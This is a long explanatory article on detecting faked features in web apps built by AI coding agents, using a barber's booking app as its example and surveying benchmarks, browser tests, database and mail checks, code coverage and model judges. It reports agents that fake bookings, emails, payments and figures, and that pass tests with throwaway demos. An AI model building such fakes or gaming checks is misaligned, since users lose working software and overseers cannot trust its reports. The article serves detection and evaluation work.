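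Sample data on a dashboard, bookings stored in a temporary list and unrequested fallbacks look most like habits carried over from demo code, encouraged by vague requests. Goedecke's agents added fallbacks that no test required. This explanation is the least tested. Researchers could test it directly by having agents build the same app with full access and no visible tests, and telling only half of them that real customers will use it.

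A grader doesn't need to know any of this to decide whether a feature works. The barber loses the booking in every case, so every case should fail. Checking the agent's actions can also be more reliable than asking another model whether the agent cheated. In 60 recorded runs of the order-matching task, Kezendirane used a simple program to look for two actions, marking unfinished orders complete and removing them from the list. The program caught all 14 runs in which the agent had tried either, with one false alarm among 35 honest failures. The best AI model in the main comparison caught nine, also with one false alarm. The program can't catch tricks it wasn't written to detect, and Kezendirane notes that even these labels don't separate a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

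The cause matters to whoever has to fix the app or the agent. If the confirmation emails in a barber's app are fake because the agent had no mail account, a better test will reveal the problem, but the barber still has to open an account.

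## Which tests run from outside can a fake not pass?

The barber can't read code or query a database, but can still test the booking app much more thoroughly than the basic check, which ends when the app displays "Booking confirmed". A stronger check then looks for things that should be true if the booking is real.

### Eight ways to continue the test

Each test starts with a customer booking Tuesday at 10:00 under a random name. The tests differ in what the tester does next:

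1. Random value: open the owner's list of bookings from the menu, without reloading the page, and look for the name.
2. Reload: reload the page and look for the name again.
3. Fresh session: log in as the owner in a new browser that has no stored data, and look for the name.
4. Second user: open the booking page as another customer in a separate browser, and check that Tuesday at 10:00 is no longer available.
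5. Another screen: check that the number of bookings on the dashboard has gone up by one and that the confirmation email has arrived.
6. Conflict: before the booking, open the page in a second browser. After it, try to book the same slot there. The app should refuse.
7. Restart: restart the server, reload the page in the first browser, and look for the name.
8. Cut-off: disconnect the database or the mail service and use the app again. It should report a problem and not carry on as usual.

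The first six tests need only two browsers and an inbox. The last two need control of the server, which a benchmark has. The barber may be able to restart the app but probably can't disconnect its database.

The name has to be random because a fake may come with sample bookings, and "Ada Park" could be one of them. If the name includes eight random hexadecimal digits, the chance that a fixed list contains the right one is:

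1 / 16⁸ ≈ 1 in 4.3 billion

It is harder for a tester to make a dashboard show a random number, so the tester should check how the number changes. "Bookings today: 12" could be right by luck, but if the dashboard still shows 12 after the tester makes three more bookings, it is wrong.

In Playwright, the random value and the fresh session take only a few more lines than the basic test:

```js
test('a booking reaches the owner', async ({ browser }) => {
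  const name = 'Ada ' + crypto.randomUUID().slice(0, 8);

  const customer = await (await browser.newContext()).newPage();
  await customer.goto('http://localhost:4173/');
  await customer.getByRole('button', { name: 'Tuesday 10:00' }).click();
  await customer.getByLabel('Name').fill(name);
  await customer.getByLabel('Email').fill('ada@example.com');
  await customer.getByRole('button', { name: 'Book this slot' }).click();
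  await expect(customer.getByText('Booking confirmed')).toBeVisible();

  const owner = await (await browser.newContext()).newPage();
  await logInAsOwner(owner); // signs in and opens the list of bookings
  await expect(owner.getByText(name)).toBeVisible();
});
```

Each call to `newContext` opens a separate browser profile with its own cookies and local storage, so the customer and the owner share nothing except the server.

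### Which fake fails which test

The table assumes that the rest of the app is honest. "Fails" means that the test exposes the fake.

| Fake | Random value | Reload | Fresh session | Second user | Another screen | Conflict | Restart | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message with no request behind it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| List in the page's memory | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
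| Local storage | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| List in the server's memory | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Fixed server reply | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Typed-in dashboard figures | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Invented slots after an error | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
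| Email function that sends nothing | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

A booking saved in the browser's local storage passes the restart test because it was never on the server. A tester who reloaded the page, restarted the server and still saw the booking could reasonably conclude that the app had stored it properly. The tester needs a second browser to detect the fake, as a second account in the same browser isn't enough.

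The list in the server's memory passes six tests, including the conflict test. The simplest version fails that test by accepting both bookings, but one more line of code can search the list and refuse the second. Other refusals are even easier to fake, because code in the browser can reject an empty name or a malformed email address without contacting a server. A test with invalid input therefore gives little evidence about the server. A conflict between two customers is much better evidence, because the app can detect it only if both bookings reach the same place.

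Apps with real functionality can also fail the conflict test. *SWE-WebDevBench*, which compared six app-building platforms, found scores as low as 6% for handling simultaneous actions. A double booking is a serious fault, but it doesn't prove that the functionality is fake. Refusal tests are still necessary because a login form that accepts any password will pass every test that uses the correct one.

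The fixed server reply fails the random-value test only if the page fetches its list of bookings from the server. Some pages instead add a new booking to the list as soon as the server reports success. The name then appears, and the test doesn't catch the fake until the tester reloads the page.

Checking the inbox exposes the page-memory and local-storage fakes as well as fake emails. Both can show the right number of bookings on the dashboard, but code in a browser can't contact a mail server directly, so no confirmation arrives.

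The invented slots are easy to miss because the bookings are real. The error handler always offers the same three times, so Tuesday at 10:00 is still offered after someone books it. A tester who looks only for the customer's name won't notice this.

The cut-off test catches every fake in the table because it applies the definition of a fake directly. The tester has to disconnect the right component, since an app with a fake email function will still break if its database is missing. The tester also has to log in first, because the login may need the database too, and without logging in the tester can't reach the features being tested. Some working apps will also look fake, because a well-designed server may confirm the booking while the mail service is down and send the email an hour later.

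### Fakes that survive

A fake can pass all eight tests. Suppose the barber also asks for an estimate of what share of customers will return, and the server queries the database, ignores the result and displays 82%. The query appears in the database log, and disconnecting the database makes the page show an error, as it should. While the database is connected, the page shows a plausible figure that the barber has no way to check.

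Deletion is another difficult case. If a customer asks the shop to delete their details, the app can remove them from every screen but keep them in the database, which looks the same from outside as real deletion.

Some effects happen too late for the test to observe. A reminder due the day before an appointment won't arrive while the tester is watching, though moving the server's clock forward might help. Other effects happen where the test can't observe them, such as a text message arriving on a real phone. Tests also miss any fake in a feature that the test plan leaves out.

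Files on the server's own disk are a borderline case. A booking stored in one survives a restart but disappears if the hosting company replaces the server with a new copy. Tran and colleagues tell agents to keep any data that isn't in the database in ordinary files inside the app's container, the sealed package in which it runs. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but the barber's bookings would be lost if the host discarded the container at every update.

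### What Vibe Code Bench tests

Vibe Code Bench already uses several of these steps. Its workflows contain 10,131 steps in all, and each workflow has its own accounts and data as well as a fresh browser session. Tran and colleagues published the ten workflows for one app, the short-message social network:

| Test | Use in the ten published workflows |
|---|---|
| Random value | Yes, in effect. The names and posts are fixed, but the building agent doesn't see them |
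| Reload | Not as a separate step |
| Fresh session | Only at the start of each workflow |
| Second user | In three workflows, but in the same browser |
| Another screen | Yes, including profiles and notifications |
| Invalid or conflicting input | Guests must not be able to post, and a post of 281 characters must be refused |
| Restart | No |
| Cut-off | No |

The fresh sessions don't test whether data survives from one session to the next. They are meant to keep workflows from interfering with one another, so each workflow signs up its own members and looks only for data it has just created. The app's specification even requires that the main workflows can run in one browser session.

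An app that kept everything in local storage could therefore pass all ten workflows. It could hold two accounts, let one follow the other, and show a notification after the tester switched accounts, but it would be useless as a social network. The prompt forbids this design, and there is no evidence of how often agents tried it.

The original scoring also allowed some mistakes. A workflow passed if at least 90% of its steps succeeded, a threshold that Krishnan says the team based on how often human testers agreed. In the workflow where one member follows another, the last of 11 steps checks that the followed member gets a notification. An app with fake notifications could fail only that step and still pass:

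10 / 11 ≈ 90.9%

The average workflow has about 10.5 steps, so many workflows could pass despite failing the one step that would have exposed a fake. In November 2026, Vals AI began requiring every step to succeed and re-graded the existing apps. All the scores fell, even though the new grading also stopped counting failures caused by the testing agent.

Models have improved a lot since the March 2026 paper, in which the best score was 61.8%, by GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83.52% under the stricter rule, and Vals AI lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 80.88% and Gemini 4 Neon at 80.23%.

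### What ViBench tests

ViBench also relies on written test plans, and Vaezipoor mentions one in which the testing agent plays a round of Mafia, a party game with secret roles. A round tests shared data well because it needs several players and the game has to show each of them something different. If the players use separate browsers, an app that keeps the game in one browser's memory can't pass.

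Besides clicking, the testing agent can simulate a lost connection, handle files, and test apps that keep each customer's data separate, according to ZenML. These abilities would cover parts of the cut-off and second-user tests, though ZenML doesn't describe using them against fakes.

When Zhong and colleagues published ViBench, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a fully correct result on the first try in 46% of cases, and GPT-5.2 did so in 42%. No open-weight model got above 12%. In the most recent leaderboard figures Vaezipoor reports, from May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 86.5%. These newer figures cover 24 apps, all built from scratch, while the paper used 15 apps and also had models extend existing ones, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

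The extension tasks may expose fakes indirectly. Seven of the nine models in the paper did worse when they added features to their own apps than when they extended a clean reference version. If the first version of the barber's app keeps bookings in the page's memory, an agent asked to add a monthly report has no saved bookings to count. But ordinary bugs and messy code also make an app harder to extend, and Zhong and colleagues describe the general problem as compounding errors. Their results don't show how much of the difference came from fakes.

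### Do testing agents think of these tests themselves?

Vibe Code Bench and ViBench give the testing agent a plan. The barber has no plan, so an agent that tests the barber's app would have to write one. In *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents do this. They used Lovable, a commercial app builder, to make 100 apps. People then wrote and carried out 1,750 checks on the apps, and 448 of the checks failed.

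Many of the checks test rules that the request doesn't state. For example, two users must not be able to reserve the same meeting room at overlapping times. The conflict test in the barber's app checks the same rule.

Each testing agent read the request, wrote up to 20 checks of its own, and carried them out in a browser. GPT-5.1 found the most defects, but that was only 33.3% of them, and most models found less than a quarter. Only 25.8% of the defects that GPT-5.1 reported on the human checks were real. Since 25.6% of those checks had failed in the first place, picking them at random would have been about as accurate. (The comparison is rough, because the published scores are averages over apps.)

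The agents' biggest problem was deciding what to test. Their lists covered 76% to 83% of the human checks on basic functions, but only 40% to 54% of the checks on rules and conflicts. Kong and colleagues then gave four of the models the human checklist, and the two strongest found far more of the broken rules:

| Model | Broken rules found with its own checklist | With the human checklist |
|---|---|---|
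| GPT-5.1 | 27.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3% | 72.6% |

This is encouraging for anyone who can write a good test plan, because the result of a step such as booking the same room twice is usually easy to see.

The results are less encouraging for catching fakes because agents tended to mark a check as passed when they saw no clear evidence of a problem, and a good fake provides none. The prompt for writing checks also included an instruction to use the data already in the app and not to create new data for testing, which discourages the random-value test.

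The benchmark also can't count convincing fakes, because people used the apps to decide which checks had failed. The answer key records any fake that fooled them as a pass, so an agent that detected it would lose points for a false alarm. The models are from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may well be better testers.

*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) reports a much better result with a smaller test. Its testing agent ran two test cases on each of 20 apps, half of them working and half broken. It never passed a broken app, and its five mistakes were all false alarms about working ones. But with only 20 evaluations of broken apps, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence). The agent was also given its test cases, so the result fits the improvement that Kong and colleagues saw with a human checklist.

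*Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) has since provided a larger collection of test material, with 102 apps that Claude Opus 4.6 built from demanding requests, each in a single attempt. Eleven apps in one category had 32 known bugs between them. Nobody planted these bugs, so it would be useful to count how many such bugs are fakes.

### Breaking the connection

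The closest published relative of the cut-off test comes from a Stanford course project in winter 2025. McLaughlin, Mo and colleagues, in *AppBench*, wrote nine requests for apps and a library of testing tools. One tool intercepts the requests that a page sends and makes them fail. In Playwright, this takes one line:

```js
await page.route('**/api/**', (route) => route.abort());
```

McLaughlin and colleagues used the tool to see how the interface handles errors, but it could also catch fakes. One of their apps lets the user enter a city and fetches its weather from an outside service. If the tester blocks that request and enters a city the app hasn't looked up before, any temperature that appears is made up.

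Another of the requests asks for stock prices that update in real time. A fake can be convincing here, because a program can move a price up and down at random and the chart will look live. It gives itself away if the price keeps moving after the tester has blocked the connection. (The tester has to block the right kind of connection, since live prices often arrive over a channel that the line above doesn't cover.)

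Blocking requests in the browser is much easier than disconnecting a database, but it catches fewer fakes. In the booking app, it exposes the three fakes that never contact the server, because they still confirm the booking. A fake server that returns a fixed reply passes this test, because the blocked request never reaches it and the page reports an error, as a working app would. To expose that fake, the tester has to cut the connection between the server and the database.

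### What a low score leaves out

Claude Fable 5.2 fails about one test in six on Vibe Code Bench, and the leaderboard doesn't show how many of those failures were fakes. A step that checks for a booking on the owner's page fails whether the agent faked the booking, forgot the page, or made a mistake in a query.

Tran and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.3% on apps that needed neither email nor payments and 29.6% on the seven that needed both. Faked emails and payments could account for part of that drop, but so could the difficulty of connecting three services correctly. The researchers sorted failures into six categories, none of them for fakes, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from faking.

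*SWE-WebDevBench* reports that polished interfaces hid missing or broken backends across its sample of six platforms and three types of business. But "missing or broken" doesn't separate fakes from ordinary failures, and the sample is small.

Benchmarks could provide more information from the same tests by recording which one each feature fails first. A booking that survives a reload and appears in a second browser, but disappears when the server restarts, was almost certainly stored in the server's memory. One that survives the restart but never appears in a second browser was probably in local storage. Neither pattern shows why the agent built the app that way, but both are much more informative than a record that the workflow failed.

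## What does inspection behind the interface add?

Suppose the barber wants customers to pay a deposit when they book. A tester enters a test card number from the payment company. The page displays "Deposit paid", the owner's list marks the booking as paid, and a receipt arrives by email. A function that returns "paid" without contacting the payment company could produce all of this. The tester can check the payment company's records, which will include a test payment only if the app submitted one. A bank statement wouldn't help, because test payments don't move money even when the app works.

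A "live" feed can be hard to check from outside. If a program on the server invents stock prices, they reach the page over a real connection and stop when the tester blocks that connection, as real prices would. The tester has to find out whether the server gets its prices from an external source.

### Searching the stored records

The most direct inspection is to book under a random name and then look for that name in the database. FullStack-Bench's log check looks for the right kind of database activity, but this search looks for one particular value, so unrelated queries can't satisfy it. With PostgreSQL, it takes one line:

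```sh
pg_dump "$DATABASE_URL" | grep "7f3a91c2"
```

The first command writes out the whole database as text, and the second prints every line that contains the random part of the name. The grader doesn't need to know whether the agent called the table "appointments" or "reservations", or whether it put first and last names in separate columns. If no line matches, the booking may exist only in the page, in local storage or in the server's memory, or the server may have returned a fixed reply. The search detects all of these cases without a restart or a second browser.

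The same search can check whether data was deleted, which outside tests can't. But a customer's name that remains after a deletion request isn't always a fault, since the shop may have to keep its invoices.

The search can also fail apps with no faked features. It won't find a name that the app encrypts before storing, and a tip calculator has no records to find. The test plan therefore has to specify which features need storage, based on what the request implies.

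The other objection is that the command works only with PostgreSQL, while the barber left the choice of database open. This restriction is a real drawback for a benchmark, though some benchmarks have already accepted it. Tran and colleagues chose a browser agent partly because it required no changes inside the apps. They still had to prescribe the interface tools and the database service, because otherwise the apps varied too much to evaluate consistently. Their grader already receives each app's database along with its code, so searching the database would not restrict the building agent any further.

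*IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 80 programming tasks in eight unpublished projects, includes tools that would suit this job. For tasks that use a particular set of web technologies, including the MongoDB database, the coding agent gets one tool for sending requests to the server and another for querying the database. A grader could use the first to make a booking and the second to check whether it is in the database. In IDE-Bench, however, the tools are given to the agent being tested, while the grader runs a test suite and compares the agent's changes with a reference solution. An app built from an open-ended request has no reference solution.

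*BackendForge* lets the server use any database but specifies its addresses. Each task includes a public description of the requests the server must accept, 2,345 operations in all, so the same tests work on a server in any language. However, the grader can check only the server's replies. This is less of a problem for a single app like the barber's, because the grader can find the database in the finished app's settings.

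### When the record exists but the calculation doesn't

A stored record doesn't prove that the right process produced it. A booking could have the right name and the wrong price. An agent could also save "82%" in a table, so that the application reads its estimate of returning customers from the database instead of calculating it.

Access to the database helps here because the grader can change the data as well as read it. The grader can fill a copy of the barber's app with a year of invented bookings in which 20 of 100 customers came back, then replace them with a year in which 80 came back. A reasonable estimate need not be exactly 20% or 80%, but it should change. If the page shows 82% both times, the figure doesn't depend on the bookings.

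### Watching the outgoing calls

Of the 100 apps in Vibe Code Bench, 28 need email, payments or both. A grader could check what the benchmark's test mail server and payment service received.

Stripe, a payment company, inspects behind the interface in its benchmark of 11 coding environments. Liang and Ho explain in *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?* that some graders check for a record at Stripe that matches a payment made in the browser. A function that only returns "paid" can't create that record. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on the four tasks that involved both an interface and a server, so graders of this kind don't seem too strict for honest work to pass.

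For other services, the grader can route the server's outgoing traffic through a proxy, a program that forwards each request and records its destination. If the app reports sending a text-message reminder but the proxy recorded no request to the phone company, the agent has probably replaced the company's package with a stub. The proxy would also expose the invented stock prices, because the server never contacts a source of prices.

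A server with a working price feed may fetch prices once a minute and answer from memory in between, so the grader has to watch for more than a minute. A list of the destinations a server contacts also doesn't show whether the calls succeeded. In Leth's case, the site did contact the search service, but the service rejected every submission.

Logs are better evidence when the agent being checked did not write the logging code. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use websites and judged their success from the sites' own logs. One set-up reported finishing all 152 tasks, but the logs confirmed only 59% of them. Those logs were good evidence because the researchers had built the sites. In a generated app, the building agent also writes the logging code, and the faked email function in the booking app logs every email as sent. The mail server's records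 are much better evidence of whether an email was sent.

Even a genuine record at the payment company doesn't always show that an app handles payments correctly. In *Alipay-PIBench*, Ying, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents add payments to existing software, including a doctor's appointment system. One requirement is to mark an order as paid only after reliable confirmation from the payment company. An app that instead trusts a message from the visitor's browser would leave a genuine record for every real payment, but it would also accept a booking from someone who sent the message without paying. Some tests check for this kind of mistake by sending the server payment notices with invalid signatures or wrong amounts.

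### Measuring which code runs

Code coverage is the share of a program that runs during a test. *WebCraftBench*, published by Liu and colleagues in September 2026, uses it to help a browser agent find features it might otherwise miss. A tool adds a counter to every statement in the app's browser code. If three interactions in a row don't reach any new code, a second model reads the code that hasn't run and suggests in plain language what to try next. The browser agent never sees the code. It stops when it considers the testing complete or after 100 steps.

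The researchers compared exploration with and without these suggestions on 360 apps built by Claude Opus 5. Function coverage is the share of an app's functions that ran at least once:

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Median function coverage | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| Apps below 90% | 139 | 99 |
| Apps at 100% | 38 | 52 |
| Apps below 70% | 17 | 15 |

The last row hardly changed because most of those apps had a fault that blocked access to other features, such as an entry page that immediately showed an error. Adding the counters failed for only 7 of the 6,273 apps in the main experiment, so the method is practical. It could help with fakes indirectly, by getting more features tested.

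Coverage doesn't detect fakes by itself. All the code behind the fake button that only writes "Booking confirmed" runs when someone clicks it, so its coverage is 100%. A working button also has error-handling code, which shouldn't run during a successful booking, so its coverage may be lower. WebCraftBench also covers only tasks without a server, and its validation doesn't address fakes. Its scores matched people's preferences in 168 of 197 pairs of apps, but people can prefer an app that doesn't work. In the clearest disagreement, the person chose a polished game that crashed over a plainer one that worked.

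The counters would be more useful on particular lines. For example, if the error handler that supplies invented slots runs during an ordinary booking, the slots on the page aren't real. If the booking test passes but the function that saves bookings never runs, that is also suspicious.

*Building to the Test* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside web apps. Agents with access to the tests passed them by putting the tested behavior in a throwaway demo, while the library they had been asked for was unused or missing. One of the paper's checks is a "no-op ablation", which replaces code with a version that does nothing. For the booking app, the grader would empty the function that saves bookings and repeat the test. If the booking still appears on the owner's page, it doesn't come from that function. This is the cut-off test on a smaller scale, and it also works for features such as the estimate,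 which have no separate component to disconnect. However, the grader has to find the right function first.

### Searching the source code

A text search for words such as "mock", "dummy" or "TODO" is quick and will find careless fakes, but it will also flag a lot of legitimate code. Web forms use the word "placeholder" for the gray hint inside an empty field, test folders are full of mocks, and a seed script is supposed to contain sample bookings. Even a hard-coded list of opening hours may be what a barber wanted in a booking app.

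The more serious problem is that a server can return a fixed "confirmed" without any suspicious words in its code. For example, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) counts a function that always returns the same value as unfinished only if it also contains a placeholder comment or similar wording. This rule is sensible because many legitimate functions return constants, but it misses stubs without such wording.

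Checking whether the expected code is present has the opposite weakness, because the code can be there without working. Ying and colleagues found that agents passed 92.8% of the source-level checks on basic payment tasks, 73.2% of the integration tests and 78.2% of the end-to-end tests. For payments inside a mobile app, they passed 83.0% of the source checks but only 38.6% of the integration tests. The agents had often added the expected payment code without fully connecting it. These results are a good reason not to treat the presence of payment code as evidence that payments work, although the researchers warn that the scores don't show which method is more accurate, because each checks different requirements.

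### Asking a model to read the code

A model can trace a figure on the page back to where it came from, which a text search can't do. How useful this is depends on how often the model gets it right.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, tested something close to this with 502 checks of whether a web page could do a particular task. Two language models read only the code, while a browser agent, UI-TARS-1.5, operated the page. The published scores fit 279 working features and 223 broken ones, which makes it possible to calculate how many broken features each judge accepted:

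| Judge | What it examined | Working features accepted | Broken features accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Code | 90.0% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Code | 93.5% | 51% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Running page | 70.3% | 19% |

The models that read code found the relevant parts but couldn't tell whether they would work. The browser agent's main problem was that it couldn't always operate features that did work. Li and colleagues combined the two methods by accepting a dynamic feature if either judge accepted it, which slightly improved agreement with people. To catch fakes, it would make more sense to require both. If GPT-4.1 and the browser agent made their mistakes independently, together they would accept only 8% of the broken features, but also only 63% of the working ones:

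0.43 × 0.19 ≈ 0.08

0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63

The 8% is too optimistic for convincing fakes, because the browser agent would accept nearly all of them.

These models are old, but results for newer ones vary widely. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if coding agents had met specific written requirements. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%, averaged over met and unmet requirements, against a human reference score of 90.5%. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0% of wrong work as a reviewer. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40.4%, but it also rejected 58.4% of correct work. Its verdicts were almost useless because it was about as likely to reject correct work as wrong work. Neither study reports results for faked functionality separately.

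In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested whether models could detect reward hacking, including hardcoded values, in 517 synthetic records of coding sessions, 249 of which contained no hacks. GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged each record separately and 63% when it could compare several, on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed a great many hacks.

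The judges often excused degenerate code, which includes hardcoded values, as poor engineering. They also tended to clear the agent if it had been open about a shortcut or if the user had accepted the result. A grader can avoid much of this by asking a factual question with a checkable answer, such as "Which line produces the number of bookings on this page?", instead of asking whether the agent cheated.

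Gabor and colleagues found model judges highly effective on short contest programs. But people couldn't review every submission the judges cleared, and the researchers assumed those submissions were honest, so the study is better evidence about false alarms than about misses.

None of these studies measured how well a judge recognizes known fakes in complete generated apps, so the error rate for the barber's app is uncertain.

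It also matters who writes the judge's criteria. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent reads an existing project and writes a list of criteria, including some for integrity. A model then uses the list to grade code changes without running the code. A generated app has no earlier version to read, so its criteria have to come from the request, and agents easily write criteria that are too strict. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) had four coding agents write checks from specifications, and none produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. The false alarms came from checks that demanded more than the specification did. A judge of the booking app could make the same mistake by rejecting sample bookings that the barber had requested, or by requiring a database when a file would do.

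A judge should also be allowed to leave a case undecided. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used two models to look for cheating in GPU programs, and let them answer "uncertain" when reading the code wasn't enough to decide. In an app, a feature marked "uncertain" can be tested again.

### An affordable combination for the booking app

A grader can get most of the benefit without reading all the code. The browser agent has to run anyway, which costs about 2 dollars per app on Vals AI's benchmark, and the first few inspections add only some short commands:

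1. Have the browser agent book a slot under a random name and email address, pay the deposit with a test card, and look for the booking on the owner's page in a fresh browser.
2. Search the database for the random part of the name.
3. Ask the mail server for a message to that address, and the payment company for the matching test payment.
4. Check whether any error handler ran during the booking and supplied data to the page.
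5. For figures that these steps don't cover, such as the estimate of returning customers, ask a model which line of code produces each one. Allow it to answer "uncertain".
6. Test every suspicious or uncertain answer by changing the stored data or emptying the function.

The text search can suggest places to look in step 5, but a match shouldn't fail a feature. Neither should the model's opinion, as the invented figures from earlier illustrate. Of 100 booking features, 80 passed the screen-level check, and 10 of those were convincing fakes. Suppose a judge reads the code of all 80 and makes mistakes at GPT-4.1's rates. It would flag about 6 of the 10 fakes, but also 7 of the 70 features that work:

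10 × 0.57 ≈ 6

70 × 0.10 = 7

Failing every flagged feature would fail more genuine features than fakes. If the grader instead ran another test on each flagged feature, it would need 13 extra tests rather than 80, and the genuine features could still pass. The judge would still miss the other 4 fakes, so the database and mail searches should come first and cover every feature that is supposed to store or send something.

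## Can the building agent catch its own fakes?

An outside grader finds faults after the app is finished. The agent building the app could find many of them while it can still fix them. Suppose it has added the barber's "Book this slot" button but accidentally left out the code behind it. If it clicks the button and nothing happens, it can write the missing code.

The same click doesn't expose the fake if the button displays "Booking confirmed" without making a booking, because the agent sees the message it expected and moves on. A test may not catch it either, because the agent will probably base the test on the same idea of the feature it had when it wrote the code. For example, if it treated a booking as a form followed by a message, it will test for the message.

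### Replit's testing agent

Replit tried to solve its problem with painted doors by having its agent test the apps it builds. In the version called Agent 3, a separate testing agent does this. ZenML's summary of Replit's engineering post describes the process, which comes down to five steps:

1. The building agent calls a testing agent that starts with a fresh context, without the builder's long history of edits and error messages.
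2. The tester writes short pieces of browser code and runs them in a session that stays open, so later steps can use the results of earlier ones.
3. It can query the app's database, but only to read from it.
4. The system captures logs from the browser and the server.
5. The tester returns a summary to the builder, which repairs what failed.

Replit reports a median cost of $0.20 per session.

These tools would be enough to expose most of the fakes in the booking app. The tester could book a slot under a random name and search the database for that name, and the logs could show a failed request that an error handler had hidden by returning invented slots.

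Some fakes would still be hard to catch. A tester that trusted the server's log would accept the faked emails. Read-only access stops the tester from adding a missing booking itself, but also from changing the stored bookings to see whether the estimate of returning customers changes.

The tester also has to run, and it has to use these tools for the right purpose. Replit's documentation describes the feature, App Testing, as optional, unavailable in the free mode, and limited to two kinds of web app. The building agent decides when enough has changed to justify a test. If the tester reaches a login it can't complete, it asks the user to take over. After 10 minutes without a response, it skips that step, or ends the test if it can't proceed without help. A barber who has gone back to cutting hair could easily miss the request. The barber can watch a recording of the test afterward, but a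 convincing fake would look real there too.

The design is promising, but its effect on fakes is unknown because Replit hasn't published their rate before and after testing. Catasta's figure for broken features describes apps before testing, and there is no matching figure for finished apps.

### Do agents that test more build better apps?

Tran and colleagues compared 16 models on Vibe Code Bench and found that those that used their browser more often while building an app tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.72, both before and after they controlled for how long the models took. The number of code edits had almost no correlation with the score (0.09).

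With only 16 models, the estimate is imprecise. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.90. There are also several reasons not to read it as the effect of testing:

- A more capable model may both test more and write better code.
- The prompt ordered every model to test its app, so the models that tested little may simply have been worse at following instructions.
- Three of the weaker models had no usable browser vision, which could have made them worse at both building and testing.
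- The models could also use the browser to look up documentation, so not every browser call was a test.

Tran and colleagues go further when they compare two related models. GPT-5.2 made 26.4 browser calls per app and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex made 9.4 and scored 37.9%. They write that self-testing explains the gap. But GPT-5.2 also ran at a higher reasoning setting and worked for 82.9 minutes per app instead of 32.2. Both models therefore used the browser about once every three minutes:

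82.9 / 26.4 ≈ 3.1 minutes

32.2 / 9.4 ≈ 3.4 minutes

GPT-5.2 did more of everything, so this comparison can't show which part of the extra work mattered.

A better way to find out is to change how much an agent tests, as *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did with 500 repair tasks in existing Python projects. With the usual prompt, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in only 2.4% of tasks and solved 359. When the prompt told it to write them, it did so in nearly all tasks but still solved 359, with 27 newly solved tasks offsetting 27 it no longer solved.

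The researchers also told two other models not to write test files. Kimi K2 Thinking then solved 13 fewer tasks and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer, but neither drop was statistically significant. Both models used far fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

This doesn't mean that testing is useless for generated apps, because the agents could still try out code without saving a test file and run the projects' existing tests, which a new app wouldn't have. The result does make it less likely that telling an agent to write more tests would be enough to improve its work. The agents' test files contained more statements that print a value for the agent to look at than statements that check a value automatically. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, averaged about 20 print statements and 5 automatic checks per task. When a value is only printed, the agent has to notice for itself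 that it is wrong.

### An experiment with testing and repair

*From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for generated web apps. On 20 requests from WebGen-Bench, it compared agents that built apps without testing tools with agents that could test and repair their apps. All the agents received the same list of acceptance tests in advance.

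The testing and repair took three forms. In the first, the agent built one feature at a time and had up to five rounds to get each one working. In the second, it built the whole app and then had up to five rounds of testing and repair. In the third, it decided for itself when to test. The scores below are percentages, all from the same simple coding agent:

| Building model | Testing model | No testing tools | One feature at a time | Whole app | Agent decides |
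|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax-M3 | 65.1 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 | 75.0 | 79.8 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 84.4 |

In an experiment, Claude Sonnet and MiniMax improved by a large margin, 15.5 to 23.7 points. But more testing wasn't always better. When the agents decided for themselves how often to test, Claude Sonnet scored higher than MiniMax despite running the tests fewer times per session (7.3 versus 11.8).

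The gains are harder to interpret as evidence about fakes. The final score came from the same human-written tests that the agents had worked toward, with none held out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the final grader. A booking page that kept its data in the browser could pass both during development and at the end, and would then count as an improvement.

The check of the tester's accuracy has a similar limit. This is the tester that never passed a broken app but wrongly failed some working ones. Liang and colleagues wrote ten small apps and made a broken copy of each with exactly one "observable defect". They give three examples:

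- A to-do list has no "Add" button.
- A calculator subtracts when it should add.
- A login button has no code behind it.

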